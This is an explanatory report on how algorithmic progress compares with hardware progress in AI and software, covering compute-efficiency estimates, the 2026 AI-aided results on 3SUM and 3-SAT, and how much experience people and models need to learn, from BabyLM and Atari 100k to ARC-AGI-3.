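This work is also easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. An insider may record an algorithmic gain of 1.5 times, while an outsider sees only that the company used more compute at the usual 60%. Multiplying the insider's algorithmic gain by the outsider's figure for compute growth counts the same improvement twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that double counting inflates this estimate, since that rate would compound to a gain of about 16,000 times over seven years. But readers pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate and thought progress had been slower in the past.

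Byrnes tested the breakdown on nanochat, a small open-source language model by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less, and Byrnes suggested how the saving might divide:

$$\underbrace{6}_{\text{cheaper hardware}} \times \underbrace{5}_{\text{learning algorithms}} \times \underbrace{2.5}_{\text{optimizations}} \times \underbrace{8}_{\text{better data}} = 600$$

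Only the total and the price of hardware come from records. Byrnes chose the other factors to fit these, so the exercise shows only that the breakdown is possible. One reader doubted an earlier, larger figure for optimizations because GPT-2 had been trained on Google's chips, which usually waste little of their capacity.

Patel and Han's experiment, published seven months later, gives the split some support. They also started from GPT-2's recipe and data, and their factors of 12 for data and 3.7 for the recipe are close to Byrnes's 8 and 5. In both accounts, the learning algorithm contributed less than the data did. Byrnes's two factors together imply an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year, and Patel and Han measured 1.57. Both rates are well below the estimates for large models, which is consistent with the biggest gains appearing only at scale.

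Some readers thought Byrnes was still underrating algorithms. One listed 15 innovations in recent Chinese models that the ablations had not covered, and said one of them, the Muon optimizer, gave about a factor of 2 by itself. Hans Gundlach replied that the ablation study covered only innovations up to mid-2023. Byrnes had allowed a factor of 3 to 5 for learning algorithms, and he raised it to 10.

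The same reader pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two public model families from 2023 on a commonsense test using about a tenth of the compute and no distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody outside DeepMind can easily tell whether the books or unpublished methods made the difference.

### Progress that is not a saving

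Much of the work on models hardly shows up in these figures because its purpose was to make large training runs possible. As networks grow, the adjustments to their parameters can suddenly become enormous and ruin a run, or the calculation can exceed the chips' memory. Patel and Han argue that preventing such failures, rather than saving FLOP, was the main contribution of model research. A change that does nothing for a small network may determine whether a run a million times larger finishes. Their own factor of 3.7 leaves out most of this work.

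The gain from training models to reason at length is even harder to express as a reduction in compute. One of Byrnes's readers argued that a small model with this training matches a much larger one without it, so the ratio of their compute measures the gain. That works for problems the larger model can solve. But for advanced mathematics that no model of any size has solved without this training, the ratio has no finite value. Reasoning at length also moves some of the compute from training to use, so a figure for training compute alone overstates the benefit.

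The gain from reasoning training may depend on scale. This training rewards a model's correct answers, so a model that almost never gets one right has little to learn from. Forethought cites signs that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones under this kind of training. Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's gain at several scales, but nobody has done the same for reasoning training.

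## Why methods lag where they do

Software for training large neural networks has improved faster than chips, but a lot of other software hasn't. Nearly half of the textbook algorithm families made little or no progress, linear programming has fallen behind hardware since 2001, and office programs may well have become slower. The five main explanations for these lags apply to different kinds of software, so several can be true at once. Hardware and algorithms may also never have been separate enough for one to lag behind the other in any simple sense.

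### Methods that are already as fast as possible

The simplest explanation is that some methods have almost no room to improve. Mathematicians can prove this for sorting. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Comparing two items has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the orders still possible. Any method therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons for the hardest list, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort never needs more than about 19 million, so no future method can reduce that maximum by more than 2 or 3%.

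The proof covers only methods that compare items. A program can sort whole numbers without comparing them, by dealing them into piles by their last digit, then by the digit before it, and so on. Proofs of optimality often have a condition like this, and a new method may be able to avoid it.

For many important problems, nobody has proved a limit that applies to every method, so researchers have inferred one from decades of failed attempts to beat the standard algorithm. In October 2026, AI systems broke three of the best-known inferred limits.

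| Problem | Question | Supposed limit on the number of steps | Steps with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | Do any three of n numbers add up to zero? | About n² | n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | How long is the shortest route between every two of n places? | About n³ | n^2.9995 |
| 3-SAT | Can n true-or-false variables satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them? | 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero | 2^O(n/√log n) |

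Trying every combination in 3-SAT takes 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms cut this to about 2^(0.694n) by 1985, 2^(0.415n) by 1999 and 2^(0.386n) by 2018. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the supposed limit for 3-SAT, was that the number in front of n could not keep falling toward zero. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) states that the new running time holds when the number of conditions is at most a fixed multiple of n. With that running time, the number in front of n falls toward zero, although very slowly, because √log n grows without limit.

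### What had held these problems up

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents the new algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the underlying method, which the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened.

Claude's method is a new way to multiply matrices when only some entries of the result matter. Calculating each wanted entry separately is slow if there are many, while the known fast methods calculate all the entries together, which wastes work if only a few are wanted. The new method runs one of these fast methods but skips every operation that contributes only to unwanted entries. This saves little with most fast methods, but it works with one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska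 Williams had tried the same approach with other identities and failed.

An even simpler solution to 3SUM, about five pages long, followed within weeks in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026). Chan and colleagues start from the equivalent question of whether two numbers in a collection add up to a third. In binary, 5 is 0101 and 10 is 1010. No position has a 1 in both, so adding them involves no carrying, and their sum, 1111 (15), has a 1 wherever either number does. For pairs like this, adding the numbers is the same as combining the two sets of positions that hold a 1. Chan and colleagues repeatedly scramble the numbers at random until any solution is likely to take this form at least once. They then use a fast method for combining sets, doing part of the work in advance and finishing it only for the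 sums that matter.

Other researchers had published that fast method in 2010, for a different purpose. So the ingredients of one solution had been available for 16 years, and those of the other for more than 40. This is strong evidence that 3SUM had stalled for lack of an idea and not because the old algorithm was optimal. (Chan and colleagues did have the advantage of knowing that a faster algorithm existed, which makes looking for one much more attractive.)

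The new algorithms are faster than earlier proofs seemed to allow. For example, one proof showed that any method for 3SUM needs on the order of n² steps if it only tests whether simple combinations of at most three of the numbers are positive, negative or zero. The new algorithms avoid this limit because they do other things with the numbers, much as sorting by digits avoids the limit on sorting by comparisons.

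Methods can also lag partly because researchers believe they can't be improved. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) describes hypotheses of this kind as "signposts that tell us where not to look". Researchers had shown that a faster algorithm for any one of many geometric problems would give a faster algorithm for 3SUM. Anyone who believed that 3SUM could not be solved faster therefore had little reason to work on the geometric problems. One of these is deciding whether a rod can move between obstacles from one position to another.

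Fischer shows that many of these problems still look hard, because a faster algorithm for them would also give a faster way to detect four or more evenly spaced numbers in a set. Part of the evidence that this task is hard is that nobody has found a much faster method, but that was also true of 3SUM until October. Fischer's better argument is that the new technique handles relationships among three things at a time, and nobody has usefully extended techniques of its type to four.

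Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher in the field, told AFP in an interview carried by Hong Kong's The Standard that he had been a prominent skeptic of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and felt vindicated. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that a slightly weaker limit holds, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. They show that this would be enough to prove weaker versions of many results that had relied on the old hypothesis.

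### How much faster the new algorithms are

An algorithm can disprove a famous conjecture and still save almost no time. If constants are ignored, the new exponent for 3SUM reduces the number of steps by a factor of n^0.0008. For a billion numbers this is

$$\left(10^9\right)^{0.0008} \approx 1.017$$

or a saving of under 2%. To halve the number of steps, the list would have to contain 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, whereas the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For shortest paths between a million places, the saving is about 0.7%. A real program would probably be slower than the old one, because the new methods do more work per step.

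The gain for 3-SAT looks much larger on paper, but the constants matter even more. Suppose the new method takes 2^(Cn/√log₂ n) steps for some constant C, while exhaustive search takes 2ⁿ. The new method takes fewer steps only if

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{\log_2 n}} < 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > 2^{C^2}$$

With C = 2 the new method would win from 16 variables on. With C = 10 it would need more than 2¹⁰⁰.

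Press reports put the break-even point near 10 million variables, which would imply a constant just under 5. This figure has no traceable origin (Interia, a Polish news site, credits it only to an unnamed "published analysis"), and it conflicts with the algorithms themselves. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, reports a remark in Anthropic's paper that its bound beats exhaustive search only above about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ conditions, which corresponds to a constant of about 90 in the simple formula above. The main version of OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search for any problem with fewer than about 2^(10 billion) variables.

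Majdoddin also lowered the break-even point of Anthropic's algorithm, this time against the best earlier algorithms instead of exhaustive search. For problems with as many conditions as variables, careful accounting and some new steps brought it down from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still too many for anyone to write down. Majdoddin then proved that for general 3-SAT, no algorithm built in the same way can be faster than those earlier algorithms below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, at least when only the main term of the running time counts. A practical method would therefore need a different construction, because better constants won't be enough.

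Theoretical breakthroughs sometimes lead to practical ones. The ellipsoid method for linear programming was proved to run in polynomial time, but it performed badly in practice. Five years after that proof, Narendra Karmarkar published another polynomial-time method, whose descendants are now standard in commercial solvers. But the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices is still impractical after more than three decades. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, expects the new approach to have no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field, though he thinks improvements may follow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) predicts that it "will never beat CDCL", the clause-learning technique used in today's SAT solvers.

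Clause learning also shows the main weakness of optimality as an explanation for slow progress in software. Between 1999 and 2018, the best guarantee for the hardest 3-SAT problems barely changed. Over roughly the same years, the test by Fichte and colleagues found that the number of practical problems the best solver could handle on one computer about doubled. A real limit on the worst case would not have prevented that improvement. Optimality explains why simple operations such as sorting stopped improving, but very little about large programs, which are rarely near a proven limit.

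### Cheap compute and the bitter lesson

Another explanation is that cheap compute reduces the reward for finding more efficient methods. If chips double in speed every two years, a programmer who spends a year making a program 20% faster has gained what new chips would deliver in about six months. Such small improvements are often not worth the trouble, especially if they make a program harder to maintain. A tenfold speed-up, however, would take new chips almost seven years to match.

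The best evidence for this is how much faster ordinary code could run. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. A simple Python program took about seven hours. A C program tuned to the machine's processor cores and special instructions did the same basic arithmetic on the same computer in less than half a second, about 60,000 times faster. Few programmers do this kind of tuning, because most users would never notice the difference.

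But the gains from faster chips and better code multiply, so someone who needs as much speed as possible still has a reason to want both. The timing in linear programming also doesn't fit the idea that cheap compute discourages better algorithms. Chips and algorithms both improved quickly in the presidential advisers' example and more slowly after 2001, although the choice of that example probably exaggerates the slowdown in algorithms. If the idea were right, algorithms should have improved slowly at first and faster once chips slowed down.

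Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made a related argument about AI in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton wrote that researchers repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress leveled off, and eventually a more general method that could use far more compute overtook them:

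- In chess, many researchers had tried to capture how strong players understand a position. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on massive search.
- In speech recognition, programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods.
- In computer vision, hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes gave way to neural networks that learn what to look for.

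Sutton's explanation was that researchers plan as if compute were fixed, but it becomes far cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical project. Building knowledge into a system is therefore a poor use of their effort. Methods still matter in his account. He recommended search and learning because they keep improving as compute grows, and finding better ways to search or learn is algorithmic progress. The Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, is the kind of method he had in mind.

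Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in *A Better Lesson* that the successful methods also contain a lot of human knowledge. For example, the networks that took over computer vision apply the same detector at every position in a picture. People designed them this way because they realized that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right, and without this design the networks would need many more examples. Both are probably right about different kinds of knowledge. A fact that holds for every photograph remains useful at any scale, but a list of rules for recognizing cats holds a network back once it can learn better ones.

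Even the most extreme uses of brute force tend to rely on cleverness. Vice's *200 Terabyte Proof Demonstrates the Potential of Brute-Force Math* describes work by Marijn Heule and Oliver Kullmann, who used a SAT solver to produce what was then the largest proof in mathematics. They proved that it is impossible to color every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same color. This already fails for the numbers up to 7,825, which have 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colorings, far too many for any computer to check. Heule, Kullmann and a third colleague used symmetry and other shortcuts to reduce the work to about a trillion cases, which made it possible for a supercomputer to finish in two days.

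### Interfaces and special cases

The most influential explanation among software engineers comes from Fred Brooks (no relation to Rodney's argument), who managed the development of IBM's operating system for its main computers of the 1960s. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he predicted that no single technique would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided the work of programming into two parts. The accidental part comes from imperfect tools, such as slow machines or awkward programming languages. The essential part is deciding exactly what the program should do in every situation. If a share a of the work is accidental and a new tool eliminates all of it, productivity rises by a factor of

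$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

which reaches 10 only if a is at least 90%. Brooks thought earlier tools had already removed most of the accidental difficulty.

The essential part is hard partly because no two pieces of a large program are alike. Programmers turn repeated pieces into a single shared one, so programs grow by adding different pieces rather than copies. Programs also have to fit tax rules, old file formats and other companies' systems, which follow no common logic and keep changing. A chip, by contrast, contains billions of nearly identical transistors, so a way to shrink one works for all of them. Lanier's distinction between simple and complicated connections is similar, and Allen and Greaves's complexity brake applies the same idea to the study of the brain.

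Brooks added that hardware was unusually fast, rather than software unusually slow, and that no other technology had ever improved its price-performance a million-fold in 30 years. This seems right, and it suggests that hardware's speed needs explaining more than software's lag. People don't usually ask why cars and houses lag, though they also improved far more slowly than chips.

The explanation fits payroll systems and word processors well, but it can't account for most of the slow progress on algorithms. 3SUM takes one sentence to state and has no interfaces or special cases, yet the exponent in its best known running time did not improve for decades. Neural networks pose the opposite problem, because their methods improved quickly even though the networks handle special cases. A network consists mostly of identical layers, and training fills in the differences between them, so the special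 cases come from the training data instead of from programmers. That may be part of why the methods could improve so much faster than the programs around them.

### Methods that suit the chips

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had worked out the standard way to train them and the main design for recognizing images. But ordinary processors carry out only a few operations at a time, and neural networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications that can all happen at once. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, turned out to be good at this. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year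 later, another team did the same task with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips.

Good methods may be lagging today because they don't suit graphics chips. Designing a new kind of chip takes years and costs tens of millions of dollars, so few people will do it for an unproven idea. Without suitable chips, an idea may never look promising enough to justify making them.

This is hard to test because nobody knows how good the losing methods would have become with the same support. The LSTM offers a partial test. It reads one token at a time, which leaves most of a graphics chip idle during training, while a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. The updated version that Beck and colleagues tested removes the dependency that forced step-by-step training, and it did better than comparable Transformers. This supports Hooker in one respect, since the original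 idea seems to have had more potential than people thought. But researchers realized that potential by adapting the method to existing chips.

Linear programming followed a similar course. The classic methods gain little from graphics chips, but the newer solvers that use them rely mostly on multiplying matrices by vectors, which suits the chips much better. So hardware often determines which methods improve, but researchers can sometimes reformulate a method that doesn't fit. The hardware lottery can explain why one family of methods lags behind another, but not why software as a whole lags behind chips.

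### Ideas that get harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked at research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They split the growth rate of a technology into two factors:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{research effort}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured research effort as spending on research divided by the wages of skilled workers, which gives a rough number of researchers. In every area it studied in detail, including crop yields and medicine, effort rose a lot while growth stayed the same or fell, so each researcher contributed less to growth. A natural interpretation is that people find the easy ideas first.

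This could explain why progress on exact algorithms slowed after the 1970s. In the paper's most famous example, Moore's law, keeping transistor counts doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Transistor counts grew at a steady 35% a year because the industry kept hiring researchers. At the 2014 level of productivity, the research staff of the early 1970s would have increased them by only about 2% a year.

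Ideas got harder to find in hardware too, so this can explain slower progress in software only if research effort there grew more slowly or ideas ran out faster. Slower growth in effort is plausible for much of computer science, because sales of each generation of chips paid for the next, whereas nobody earns money from a slightly faster algorithm for 3SUM. AI is an exception, since companies began to spend heavily on better training methods once those methods could save them large amounts of compute.

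The events of October 2026 showed that an idea can be hard for people to find without being complicated, and that a different kind of searcher may find it quickly. Specialists had made almost no progress on 3SUM for decades, but Chan and colleagues' solution is about five pages long. Interia reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 16. Two independent discoveries on one day suggest that AI systems could by then find the result easily, though people had failed to find it for a quarter of a century. Other stalled problems may be different, since the ones that made the news are those that AI solved.

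### Hardware as a source of algorithms

All five explanations treat hardware and algorithms as separate. After Grace's report appeared in 2013, the economist Robin Hanson noted how closely its rates of hardware and algorithmic progress match, in fields as different as chess and factoring. The match would be odd if the two were unrelated, since one rate could easily have been a hundred times the other. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, has since listed possible reasons for it.

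Better hardware contributes to algorithmic progress most directly by making more experiments possible. Nobody can yet tell from theory which changes to a neural network will help, so researchers have to train networks to find out. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to learn how to balance model size against the amount of training data. Nobody could have afforded such a study on the computers of 2005. Cheaper compute lets researchers try more ideas and test each one at a scale large enough to show whether it works.

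Better hardware also makes old, unused ideas practical. In the early 1960s Robert Gallager invented a way of adding redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. Decoding these messages took more calculation than the machines of the time could reasonably manage, and engineers largely ignored the method for about 30 years. Others rediscovered it in the 1990s, and it is now part of Wi-Fi and 5G. Someone measuring progress in this field would see a jump in the 1990s and credit it to algorithms, even though cheaper chips had made an existing algorithm practical. The same is partly true of AlexNet, which combined ideas from the 1980s with two graphics cards made for video games and a training run of about six days.

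The refutations of 2026 show another way that new methods can depend on hardware. A mathematician could have found the new 3SUM algorithm with pencil and paper at any time since 1982, and no experiment with 3SUM on a large computer would have produced it. But an AI model found it, and that model could exist only because compute had become cheap enough to train it.

Still, hardware can't fully explain algorithmic progress, since every field had access to much the same chips, yet their algorithms improved at very different rates. Integer programming algorithms, for example, improved almost twice as fast as linear programming algorithms after 2001, while many textbook families hardly improved. The close match that Hanson noticed also comes from a handful of fields with patchy data. And something else could be driving progress in both hardware and algorithms. When computing becomes more useful,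 for example, more money and talented people go into both chips and programs.

For AI, where progress depends so much on experiments, the link is probably strong, and this affects how much progress should be attributed to compute. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software improves threefold, so effective compute grows by a factor of 12. Measured in doublings, compute seems to account for 56% of the growth and software for 44%. Now suppose half of the software doublings happened only because compute was growing. Growth in compute would then be responsible for 78% of the total, and if it stopped, software would improve by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, a year instead of 3. The one-half is only an illustration, because nobody has a good measurement of how much software progress depends on growing compute.

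## How much experience people and machines need to learn

Better methods have greatly reduced the compute needed to train a model, but a learner also needs experience, such as the sentences it hears or the games it plays. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Machines are usually compared with people on this measure. A twelve-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words, while a large language model trains on trillions. The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts as experience, and on some tasks the gap has closed.

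### Words, energy and arithmetic

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. Saying that many words aloud would take about 150,000 years. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a combined 30.84 million hours on graphics chips that draw up to 700 watts each.

By a common estimate, a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of twelve. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to match a brain, but in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough. One of his methods gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

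| What is counted | Child up to age 12 | Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | Model's use relative to the child's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Up to 84 million | 12 trillion | 140,000 times |
| Energy | 2,100 kWh | 22 million kWh | 10,000 times |
| Arithmetic | 4 × 10²³ FLOP (4 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²⁵) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 times (1 to 10,000) |
| Calendar time | 12 years | About 80 days, with 16,000 chips | 1/55 |

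A twelve-year-old has learned from far fewer words than Llama, but the child's advantage in computation is much smaller and may not exist. The comparison is rough, partly because the two end up with different skills. Llama can write code and translate between languages that few twelve-year-olds have heard of, but it can't do physical tasks such as making a sandwich.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that counting words misses most of a child's experience. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If two million optic nerve fibers each carry ten bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times as much as the text used for the largest language models of the time. LeCun is right that words are not the only data, but the rate per fiber is a guess, and the useful information must be far less than 10¹⁵ bytes because much of what the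 eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier.

### The gap in language data

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that large language models get 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. One possible reason is that children are born with some of the structure they need. The gap has since widened. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion in 2025. Developers kept adding text because it was cheap to obtain and made models better, not because their methods had got worse. The size of a training set therefore reflects how much text a company could get rather than the minimum its model needed.

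The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that started in 2023, tests how little text is enough to train a language model. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which allow up to 100 million and 10 million words. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of twelve, and a child in a talkative family hears 10 million in about a year and a half.

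Models in the contest have some advantages over children. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first training collections was of a kind that a child might plausibly encounter, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) adds that a model may go through its text ten times, with no limit on compute. A model in the larger track can therefore read a billion words in total, whereas children hear most sentences only once.

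One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs by the gate bark" and "the dogs by the gate barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The first year's winning models scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. In the larger track, it chose correctly in about 86% of the BLiMP pairs, while individual adults choose the intended sentence about 89% of the time. With only 10 million words of training text, it scored about 81%.

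GPT-BERT did much worse on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about objects, places and people. It got about 58% right, while guessing would get 50%. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* treats EWoK as a noisier test than BLiMP, so the exact figure may not mean much, but a twelve-year-old would surely do far better. A child-sized amount of text is therefore nearly enough for learning English grammar, but not for learning everyday knowledge, at least with current methods.

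The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks also learned by filling in hidden words. As training went on, it hid the words it still got wrong more often, so that it practiced them more. This helps a model learn more from the same text, but identifying those words takes extra compute. In 2024, the organizers had found that a submission's score depended strongly on how many FLOP its developers used.

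Nearly all of this evidence is about English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), a call for papers, adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports on a separate contest for Chinese. These contests could show whether the methods work for languages in general or mainly for English, on which contestants tuned them.

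### From weeks of Atari to two hours

Games allow a cleaner comparison because people and programs can play the same game, and we can measure how many hours each has played. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games until 2013, when one learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The network, built by DeepMind, took the last few frames as input and estimated how many points would follow from each possible joystick move. It usually chose the move with the highest estimate, then corrected that estimate based on the result.

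The version of its Atari-playing network that DeepMind published in 2015 played each game for the equivalent of 38 days. The professional games tester it was compared with had practiced each game for about two hours, so the network had about 460 times as much practice. Even then, it reached more than 75% of the tester's score in only 29 of 49 games.

For a while this inefficiency had few practical consequences. Jeen (2024) points out in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that programs trained by reward far exceed people where a computer can easily simulate new experience. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. But a program that needs 460 times as much practice as a person may be useless for the many useful tasks, such as those in robotics, that have no simulator that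 is both accurate and easy to run.

Researchers therefore set a harder test, called Atari 100k, which gives a program about two hours of play on each of 26 games. They score the results on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human tester:

$$\text{human-normalized score} = \frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{tester's score} - \text{random score}}$$

In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which averaged 194% on this scale. The average is a bit misleading because it includes a few games on which programs score many times higher than people. Its median score was 109%, still slightly better than the tester's.

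EfficientZero learns to predict what the game will do next, and before every move it uses those predictions to test possible sequences of moves. It also trains on its stored experience many times. Training on one game kept four graphics chips busy for several hours and used several kilowatt-hours, while a brain uses 0.04 kilowatt-hours in two hours. EfficientZero matched the person's playing time by using more than 100 times as much energy.

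In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues got results similar to EfficientZero's with a quarter of the computation or less, using a larger network and no planning. EfficientZero's successor raised the median to about 129% in 2024. Some games remained much too hard. In Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare and far apart, EfficientZero scored about 100 and the tester nearly 70,000. A program that never finds the points has almost nothing to learn from in two hours of play.

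The tester is also a modest standard, since record holders score far higher. But the tester had years of experience with video games and the world they depict, while the network started with random weights.

### Unfamiliar games

Current language models are in a position more like the tester's. They have already trained on an enormous amount of material, so the practical question is how much new experience they need to pick up something unfamiliar. In-context learning is a trained model's ability to do this from its input alone, with no change to its parameters. A striking case came in 2024, when Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Gemini then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. (Later experiments with other models suggested that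 most of the benefit came from the translated examples and not from the grammar explanations.)

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests this kind of learning with 135 new games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players could rely only on basic notions such as objects, gravity and inside versus outside. They also kept 110 of the games private.

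The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a person finishes a level in h actions and a model takes a, the model's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expected this to allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn, although Atari researchers had been comparing hours of play for a decade.

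When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By late July, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Claude Opus 5 at 30%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. The latest scores depend heavily on how much information a model retains between moves. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and can use its developer's tools for condensing a long history. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives several recent models' scores in the standard setup.

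| Model | Released | With provider adapter | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The adapter seems the fairer setup for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. On that basis, the best models now learn these games from less experience than people do. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about 52% fewer on average. In the standard setup, it wrote itself notes in an algebra-like shorthand that recorded where objects were and which moves it planned.

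The human baseline is also more demanding than it sounds, because the baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it and leaves out those who got stuck there. The foundation describes every game as solvable by people, meaning only that at least two of the people who tried each game finished it. In the data from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, and only 2 of 14 people finished the game bp35.

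Counting actions favors a player who thinks for a long time before moving, because thinking doesn't count as an action. Astra's run at its highest effort cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. The foundation paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, plus small bonuses. The foundation suggests that a closer comparison is the energy used by the participant's brain, worth less than a tenth of a cent per game. But the price of using a model also covers chips, staff and profit. It would be better to compare the brain's energy with the electricity the chips used, but there is no published figure for that.

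Some of the original gap probably had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text in place of colored grids and gave them to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test. The model completed every level, and people no longer needed fewer steps than it did. The copies weren't exact, and the public games are easier than the private ones, but the result suggests that in March the models had more trouble making sense of the grids than working out the rules.

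Practice may explain part of the later rise. A developer can generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, even if the real ones stay private. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks of colored-grid puzzles. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard color numbering in its reasoning, although nobody had told the model what the numbers meant. If models practiced for ARC-AGI-3 in the same way, the action counts leave out much of the experience behind the scores.

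Human-level efficiency is also limited to a few models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored under 6% in October, and the small version of Inkling 2 scored under 3% in November. The best entry in the benchmark's own contest, which requires programs that anyone can run offline, scored 72.56%, but its developers had designed it for these games. The games differ from almost everything people learn at work, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result and every level has a definite end.

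### Using compute to save data

Training compute is growing much faster than the supply of human writing, so developers have increasing reason to get more out of each page of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues asked how good a language model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute.

Training a larger network on the same text more times helps, but only up to a point. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, and that further repetition helps less and less. Eventually the network starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

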